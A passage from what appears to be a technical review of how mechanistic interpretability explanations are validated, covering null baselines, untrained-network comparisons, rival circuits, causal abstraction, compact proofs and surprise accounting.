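The equivalence test doesn't apply to the whole model, because the model always ties with itself. Shi and colleagues had the same problem with the synthetic circuits, which match their models exactly, and counted those circuits as passing without running the test. Taken literally, the formula would fail those circuits, because a circuit that always ties wins on 0% of prompts. The minimality test doesn't apply to the whole model either, because it requires adding an edge from outside the circuit, and the whole model already includes every edge.

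The whole model fails the sufficiency test only because the test compares it with random circuits of the same size. The only circuit that large is the model itself, and it can't be more faithful than itself. It would easily pass if it were compared with smaller random circuits.

The effect of ablating the whole model also depends on the replacement values. With zeros, the output is the same for every prompt. With values from a corrupted prompt, the model responds to that prompt instead. Shi and colleagues found that, on both GPT-2 tasks, ablating the whole model with corrupted-prompt values did less damage than ablating only the circuit. They concluded that damage from ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit.

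The minimality test rejects circuits padded with irrelevant edges. But because it removes edges one at a time, it can also reject a correct circuit with redundant parts and accept edges that cancel each other out.

### What rejecting a null hypothesis establishes

Passing the sufficiency test is evidence that a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, for one set of prompts and one kind of ablation. It doesn't establish that the model uses the circuit. The circuits that chose a pronoun by taking the opposite of the second person's gender would probably beat random circuits easily on the sentences used to find them.

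Even the narrow conclusion needs care if a search selected the circuit. If someone draws 1,000 random circuits and keeps the most faithful one, it will beat about 99.9% of new random circuits on the same prompts just because it was the best of 1,000. Testing it on new prompts would show how much of its advantage was luck.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis is weaker evidence than rejecting one, which is a problem for the three tests of an ideal circuit because a circuit passes them when the null hypothesis isn't rejected. A circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test (p = 0.18), but one that beats it on 20 of 100 fails (p < 0.001). A researcher could get a poor circuit to pass by collecting less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit.

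### Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Random circuits still come from a trained model. To test whether an interpretability method detects anything the model has learned, researchers can apply it to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

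- The trained model.
- The model at the start of training.
- A model with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- The same, but with the trained token embeddings kept.
- A control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never looks the same twice.

To score a feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a description of it. It then receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

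In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well. The scores differed more in the smallest model, which fits other researchers' earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. Another earlier study found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its useful concepts, such as particular words, are rare.

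The scores were high because features in the random models tended to respond to a single word or part of a word, such as "small", "tasks" or "Fest", which is easy to describe. A random network preserves such features. If a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still recover z. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments random networks with such steps often made their inputs look even sparser.

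A feature description such as "the word 'small'" can be accurate without showing anything about what the network has learned. A dictionary with one feature per token is close to a lookup table of the vocabulary. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features that responded to many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

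Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders have found learned computation. They don't conclude that the autoencoders fail on trained models. They studied only one family of models and used only one language model to write the descriptions, though the results held up with more training data and other autoencoder settings.

### The dead-salmon argument

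In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has similar problems. In their first example, some directions in the activations of BERT, a language model, correlate with whether a film review is positive (each at p < 0.05), even though the model's weights are random.

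Correcting for the number of tests would remove that result. It would not help when an effect is real but doesn't come from training. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

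They tried this on probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and used 100 randomised copies each time.

| Property | Network | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia 160M | All | Final layers |

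For the coordinates, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest of the network. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the last layer of the randomised copies still explained about 38%. Anyone who compared the trained network only with guessing would attribute to its layers information that was already in the embeddings. The null result for sentiment doesn't prove that BERT's layers add nothing, and the advantage over random copies grew in the later layers.

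This comparison also rules out the whole-model explanation. If we score explanations by the share of the network's behaviour they reproduce, the whole model scores 100% on the trained network and on all B randomised copies, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. The restatement and a complete lookup table also get p = 1, because both can be written for a random network. An over-flexible mapping fails too if it can fit the untrained copies as well as it fits the trained network.

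Comparing a circuit with random circuits won't show whether it is padded with idle components, because these don't change its score. Comparing raw faithfulness gaps could also make a good circuit in a trained model look worse than a meaningless one in an untrained model. An untrained model gives different names nearly equal probabilities, so ablation changes its score very little and almost any circuit has a tiny gap.

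Méloux and colleagues also list less drastic comparisons, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network. Each tests a different explanation of where the information came from.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. Another objection is that explanations should be judged by their practical usefulness, as Shlegeris recommended for causal scrubbing. Méloux and colleagues agree about usefulness but point out that a practical benchmark without a baseline can also give false positives.

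They are more concerned that several explanations can all beat the null hypothesis. For example, suppose components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help us choose between them. More interventions can help. If we set A to 1, the model always outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs X. Only {A, B} predicts the results of all such interventions. In a large network, though, researchers wouldn't know in advance which interventions to try.

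### A checklist for claims of minimality

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers agree on shared standards for checking such claims and keep revising those standards on a public platform. As an example, they built a simple tool that asks a language model whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for ten items.

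Most of the items are requirements discussed above. The explanation should claim a minimal or sparse circuit, the circuit should be small, and there should be evidence of sufficiency, necessity and causal effects from interventions. The examples must not be hand-picked. The remaining four items are checks that the result does not depend on luck or arbitrary choices.

- Held-out data: the circuit still works on prompts that the search didn't use.
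- Null baselines: the researchers compared their result with one from random or otherwise meaningless alternatives.
- Several seeds: repeating the work from different random starting points gives similar results.
- Ties in pruning: when removing either of two components would do equally little damage, the researchers tried both options.

If components are redundant, the last item would show that the circuit is one of several. In Lan and colleagues' example, a toy explanation of the indirect object task met eight of the ten items but had no evidence on seeds or ties.

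The whole-model explanation would fail the checklist because of its size, but a circuit with a moderate number of unnecessary components could pass. The paper's formal condition for minimality is that removing any single component makes the circuit less faithful. This is only local minimality, and a circuit can satisfy it even with many unnecessary components.

The tool also reads only the written explanation, so it can check whether researchers report a null baseline but not whether they chose a suitable one or ran it correctly. Lan and colleagues don't report how often the tool makes mistakes. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour and recommend treating the result as one consideration among many.

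## Counting rival explanations of the same network

When a network has redundant parts, several circuits can pass the same tests. The most direct way to count them is to list every possible explanation and test each one, which is feasible only for very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions. They call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that passes the tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of parameter values.

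The comparison holds the behaviour and the level of detail fixed, so two explanations count as rivals only if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

The first network computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways.

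The circuit-first search lists every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, runs each part with everything else deleted, and keeps those that always give the right answer. It then assigns each neuron a logic gate that fits its activations, but often several gates fit. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both bits are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.3 as "true", but AND if we set the threshold at 0.7.

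The algorithm-first search starts from logical formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both". For each formula, it looks for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. It keeps a mapping from steps to neurons if changing a step in the formula always has the same effect as changing the matching neurons in the network.

| Search | What passed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
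| Circuit first | Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first, two formulas | Mappings | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the tests determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the researchers considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

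Training networks on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, but gates beyond the fourth made no clear difference. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of accurate circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have three neurons each, contain 3,209 accurate circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

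### What minimality removes

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The circuit-first search requires only accuracy, so some of the 85 circuits may be padded versions of others, and the paper doesn't report how many are subset-minimal. (It does call its mappings minimal, but the word there describes how a mapping assigns activations to values, not how many components it uses.)

The appendix lists all the mappings for another XOR network, so we can check what banning superfluous steps would do. Four of 56 formulas had perfect mappings.

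| Formula | Mappings |
|---|---|
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | 2 |
| Not (both or neither) | 2 |
| Not (both or neither), and (A or B) | 4 |
| Not ((both or neither) or neither) | 4 |

The formulas in the first two rows differ only in their labels. The same neuron represents "not both" in one and "both" in the other, with true and false swapped. The last two rows are related in the same way, and each contains a superfluous step. "Exactly one of A and B is true" already implies "A or B", so adding "and (A or B)" changes nothing.

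If we merge the relabelled formulas and reject the padded ones, one algorithm remains. It still has two possible locations, because either of two neurons can represent "A or B", so minimality removes most of the 12 mappings but leaves more than one.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, as cardinal minimality would require. Cardinal minimality also couldn't choose between two circuits of the same size.

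### Parts found in every minimal circuit

A component can be essential to one minimal circuit and absent from another. Suppose a model has two subset-minimal circuits, {a, b} and {a, c}, and an idle component d.

| Component | Minimal circuits that contain it | Effect of ablating it in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| a | Both | The behaviour ends |
| b | One | None |
| c | One | None |
| d | Neither | None |

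The model needs only a, but someone who finds only {a, b} will see that circuit fail when either part is missing, and may conclude that the model needs both.

If the faithfulness test is monotonic (adding components to a circuit that passes can't make it fail), this follows from the rule for blocking sets: removing a component breaks the full model exactly when every faithful circuit contains that component. Ablating components one at a time in the full model therefore finds exactly the components that all minimal circuits share. It can't distinguish b and c, which are parts of a working mechanism, from d, which does nothing, because that requires knowing the other circuits.

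The parts that rival explanations share may not form a circuit themselves, and there may be no shared parts. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. No component appears in every minimal cause of an outage, and a technician who wants to prevent outages has to know all of these causes.

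### Learning a family of circuits

Tsui and colleagues trained a program to find as many minimal sets of components as possible. The program proposes sets and learns only whether each one is sufficient. If the reward depends on sufficiency alone, the program can include idle components without losing reward. If there is also a penalty on size, it tends to converge on the smallest set and miss the other minimal sets.

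Their solution is to reward each proposal for what it adds to the rest of its batch. If a set is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains it, assuming again that extra components do no harm. A proposal's reward is the probability that a random set contains it but no other proposal in the batch. The random set includes each component with probability 0.7, so it contains a particular set of s components with probability 0.7ˢ, which is higher for smaller sets.

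Suppose a batch contains three sufficient sets.

| Proposal | Share that contains it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.49 | 0.147 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.343 | 0 |
| {c, d} | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The padded set {a, b, c} gets no reward, because every set that contains it also contains {a, b}. The unrelated set {c, d} does get one, even though it is the same size as {a, b}.

On logical formulas with about 18 minimal sets each, the method found an average of 12 of them. A standard reinforcement-learning method with a size penalty found 1.3, and the best alternatives found 4.3.

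Tsui and colleagues then searched for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, which they divided into 476 attention heads and MLP blocks. Using resampling ablation, they accepted a circuit if its predictions diverged from the model's by less than 20% of the divergence caused by ablating every component. They describe the circuits they found for three subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Circuits found | Median size | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
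|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| Second | 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A researcher who stopped after finding one typical circuit for the first subject would have about 55 components, and at least one of the other circuits would lack most of them. The search may also have missed circuits. Finding more could only reduce the number of components shared by all circuits and increase the number that appear in at least one.

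Some of this variety may come from the test, though. A circuit can lose up to a fifth of the divergence and still pass, so many components with small effects may be interchangeable. Adding a component can make a circuit fail the test, so the researchers settled for local minimality. The circuits may therefore still contain unnecessary components.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

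A circuit shows where a computation happens. To claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a researcher also has to match the algorithm's steps with the network's activations.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the example of a task that psychologists give to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, L for whether the left pair matches and R for whether the right pair does, and answers "yes" if L and R are equal.

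An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it has on another input. On the input AA BB, both pairs match and the answer is "yes". On CD EE, the left pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on AA BB but give L its value from CD EE, the answer becomes "no". We then make the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly represent L. This is resampling ablation, except that the algorithm predicts what the new output should be. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which this prediction is right.

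Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which we can see what represents L. If the left pair is (x₁, x₂), one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the numbers match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. So L is true when the two neurons are equal.

An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network N if the two agree under all the interventions considered:

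τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the network under i and then applying τ should give the same result as running the algorithm under ω(i).

Variables in trained networks rarely match individual neurons neatly, so researchers first apply an invertible function, called the alignment map, to a layer's activations. They then swap some of the resulting coordinates between inputs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, adjusted by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the pairs task matched the algorithm after a rotation, but not when they tried to match variables directly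 with groups of neurons.

### Aligning any algorithm with a network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under five assumptions, that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The result covers interventions that use values obtained from real inputs, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind.

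1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

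The proof uses a map that computes the algorithm itself. Because no two inputs have the same activations, a complex enough map can identify the input and calculate any variable of the algorithm from it. An interchange intervention then combines this variable's value from one input with the other coordinates from another input. Usually no real input produces that combination, so the map can convert it into any activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough suitable activations, because the interventions are countable and uncountably many activations lead to a given output.

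A map of this kind could be too complex to find in practice, so the researchers trained non-linear maps on several tasks. In the most informative experiment, they had trained each network to use a known algorithm. The networks computed (p and q) or (q and r), which is equivalent to q and (p or r). One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" as intermediate steps, and the other computes q and "p or r". The table shows interchange-intervention accuracy in the layer trained to store these steps.

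| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | The same one | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | The other one | About 75% | Near-perfect |
| q and (p or r) | The same one | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| q and (p or r) | The other one | About 65% | Near-perfect |

The linear map identifies the right algorithm in both cases, while the non-linear map makes both algorithms look right.

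The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, which fail the fifth assumption, but the experiments do. On the pairs task, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy with a randomly initialised network. On the indirect object task, the researchers tested an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the two names. The algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's.

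One attempt failed on the pairs task, with an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because those maps were too small. Training can therefore fail to find a map even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

### Limits on the mapping

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, but these can miss variables that the network uses. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, encoding each symbol's position in the size of a vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and the paper finds no principled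 way to set the balance.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less likely to mislead in this way but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

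Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the indirect object experiments, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the researchers tested with new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with an untrained model, while a trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on particular names. But new inputs don't always expose a false alignment, since the wrong algorithms in the table also scored near-perfectly on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to train the map.

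Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if computing something only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, it is trivial to claim that a system computes it. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't prevent triviality if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

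Geiger and colleagues accept the result and still count all these networks as implementing the algorithms. They argue that even a contrived map tells us how to control the network, but it may not be a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using L and R, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. That prediction depends on new objects affecting L and R in the right way, which is unlikely if only a contrived map connects the variables to the system. How simple the map must be therefore depends on the system and what we want to predict.

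### One explanation or several

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm can have several valid alignments, so limiting the map doesn't by itself produce a unique explanation.

People who want a single explanation can point out that two different algorithms can't both be the one the network uses. If both pass the tests, the tests haven't established that the network uses either one. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence and adopting stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

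Intervening on single components can also rule out some rival explanations. In the earlier example of two components that copy the same input, only the circuit with both components predicted every result, although a minimality test on ordinary inputs would reject that circuit for including an unnecessary component.

The opposing view is that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control, and that several explanations of the same network can be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They suspect that in interpretability, too, evidence may not always be enough to decide between explanations.

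Accepting several explanations is much easier to justify for circuits than for algorithms. The circuits {a, b} and {a, c} can each be sufficient without contradiction, because the network is redundant. For a given graph and faithfulness test, the complete list of minimal circuits is also unique, even when it contains several circuits. One circuit from the list is enough to show that a mechanism can produce the behaviour, but disabling the behaviour requires breaking every circuit on the list. No current method can guarantee that the list is complete for a model with hundreds of components.

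## Surprise accounting and proof length

Counting components can't rule out a lookup table or a restatement, so researchers can instead measure how much an explanation helps someone establish what the network does, while penalising both the explanation's length and whatever it leaves unexplained. They can check how much the explanation shortens a mathematical proof about the network, or calculate, in bits, how much of the behaviour remains a coincidence given the explanation.

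### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers then looked for proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some number b.

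Two proofs require no understanding of the model. The empty proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0, so its lower bound is b = 0. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input and counts the right answers, so b is the exact accuracy. A useful proof is much shorter than brute force but has b close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer has to carry out, because the written part of each proof is short by comparison.

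To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the models solve the task. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
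|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | 0% |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks the model only on simplified inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 12, 50, 31, 20, the simplified versions include 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. Because of how attention averages over the input, a model that is right on all the simplified versions is also right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than a brute-force proof and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

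For the sub-cubic proof, Gross and colleagues grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed that the head copies the most harmful one, instead of checking each possible third number separately. They describe such proofs as ablations with the worst possible replacement values.

The refinement in the last two rows addresses a common weakness of worst-case reasoning. Suppose two parts of a model contribute +10 and −10 to a score on some inputs, and −10 and +10 on others. Their sum is always 0, but adding each part's worst case gives −20. Separating out the variation that the parts share removes some of this gap, and here it doubled the guarantee for about the same amount of work.

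Most trivial explanations do badly by this measure. Someone who knows only that every part matters, or that the network computes what it computes, still has to run all 16.8 million inputs. Confirming the rows of a lookup table takes the same runs, and padding adds operations without strengthening the guarantee. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof has to be valid, but it can make the guarantee weak or the proof long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

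There is also some evidence that tighter guarantees reflect more accurate explanations. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number that the head attends to. This is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others, and the same kind of proof tended to give tighter guarantees for the models where it was more accurate. In the clearest case, this difference in accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

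However, length and tightness are separate quantities, and there is no agreed way to decide how many extra operations a one-percentage-point gain in tightness justifies. The empty proof is the shortest possible and brute force is the tightest, so no other proof can be both shorter and tighter than either of them. A researcher therefore needs some further reason to prefer a proof in between.

### Why guarantees weaken in larger networks

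A proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything the researcher hasn't explained. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but the proof must allow for 100 unless the researcher can show that the signs don't all agree.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. The direct path contributes almost nothing to the output, but when they simplified it and used a cruder bound on the resulting error, the guarantee fell from 63.3% to 0.0003%. When they separately simplified the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

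Later work has partly removed another obstacle, which is that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several layers of a network with a single set of features. Let εₗ be the largest possible gap after layer l between the network's activations and the crosscoder's description of them. Then

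εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δₗ is the new error it introduces. If every layer could double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 might exceed 10 after ten layers. With current crosscoders, the method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for whole models.

Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer of a small story-writing model then preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty therefore makes the features easier to reason about separately, though not yet by enough for a useful proof about the whole model.

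In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC funded Gross and colleagues' work and regards it as a step towards alternatives to proofs. It objects that a proof must account for every way parts of the network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour. That often means proving that some structure is absent, which is notoriously hard. For example, we expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because we have no reason to think that any digit is favoured, but this is hard to prove.

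ARC proposes heuristic explanations, in which we assume no structure except what someone has pointed out. Suppose an image network has a curve-detecting neuron with strong connections to a later curve detector. We would normally conclude that the first neuron drives the second. To prove this, we would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first one's effect, but in a heuristic explanation we can assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one. The conclusion is always open to revision, as it is in causal scrubbing when an adversary adds details.

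ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are, but undiscovered structure could make them wrong.

### Surprise accounting on a small circuit

Without a proof, length and tightness no longer apply, so ARC evaluates heuristic explanations by surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. One coin landing heads is 1 bit of surprise, and ten in a row are 10 bits. The formula is

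total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason, or how many free parameters the explanation has. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who knows the explanation. These terms correspond roughly to proof length and tightness, but we can add them because both terms are in bits.

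ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Two trees, each made of seven AND and OR gates, both combine all eight inputs into a single value, and a final OR gate joins the two values. NOT gates reverse some of the values in the circuit. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
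|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two trees follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, AND in one tree always matches OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate could have been AND or OR, so specifying that it is OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise.

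The third row compares the two trees. There are 15 pairs of matching positions where a NOT gate could be. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, both do or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits. Because of the pattern, matching values next to the inputs are always opposite. If we treat the AND and OR gates as random, the correlation between matching values halves with each layer, reaching −0.125 for the two values that enter the final gate. The final gate then outputs TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits.

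The last row adds the fact that wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the second tree always gives the opposite of the first. One of the two values must therefore be TRUE, which leaves no remaining surprise.

The patterns are useful only together. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and saves barely more than that. If we noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates first, it would take 7 bits to state and save nothing, so the total would rise to 114.25 bits. A search that adds one observation at a time could easily stop at about 107 bits, much as a search that removes one component at a time can miss a pair that cancels out.

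ARC knows that a better explanation is unlikely because its researcher built the circuit by choosing the first tree at random and then making a negated copy of it. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. Someone who examines 1,024 random circuits and keeps the best has applied 10 bits of optimisation, so a one-in-1,024 coincidence in the chosen circuit needs no further explanation. If the total surprise is much greater than the optimisation, there is probably structure left to find.

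### What trivial explanations cost

A lookup table that lists all 256 of the circuit's outputs leaves none of them unexplained. But each row could have been different, so the table itself contains 256 bits of surprise, and the total is the same as with no explanation.

A lookup table can still be an acceptable explanation if there is no better one. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 words, with the two answers about equally common. A table takes 1,000 bits to specify. If a rule that takes 30 bits to specify correctly predicts 95% of the answers, the surprise given the rule is 950 × log₂(1/0.95) + 50 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 286 bits, for a total of 316, so the rule is a much better explanation than the table. But if the network has memorised arbitrary answers, no such rule exists, and ARC accepts the table as good enough.

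The whole-model explanation doesn't reduce the surprise either. Specifying the entire circuit takes 45 bits: 15 for the gate types and 30 for the places where a NOT gate could be. But a list of gates gives no reason to expect TRUE more often than FALSE. To find out, we would have to run the circuit on every input, which brings back the 256 bits. The restatement fails for the same reason, and irrelevant details only add to the first term.

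Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a method that chooses the model of a dataset with the smallest total number of bits needed to state the model and then the data given the model. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, this method would choose the model "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits to state. That model summarizes the outputs well but doesn't explain the circuit. In surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed, and the goal is to explain why this particular arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE. Answering "because it is always TRUE" only restates the behaviour and leaves 256 bits to account for.

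### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The circuit was an easy case because its designer knew the answer. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies the same accounting to trained networks. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which they read one number at a time.

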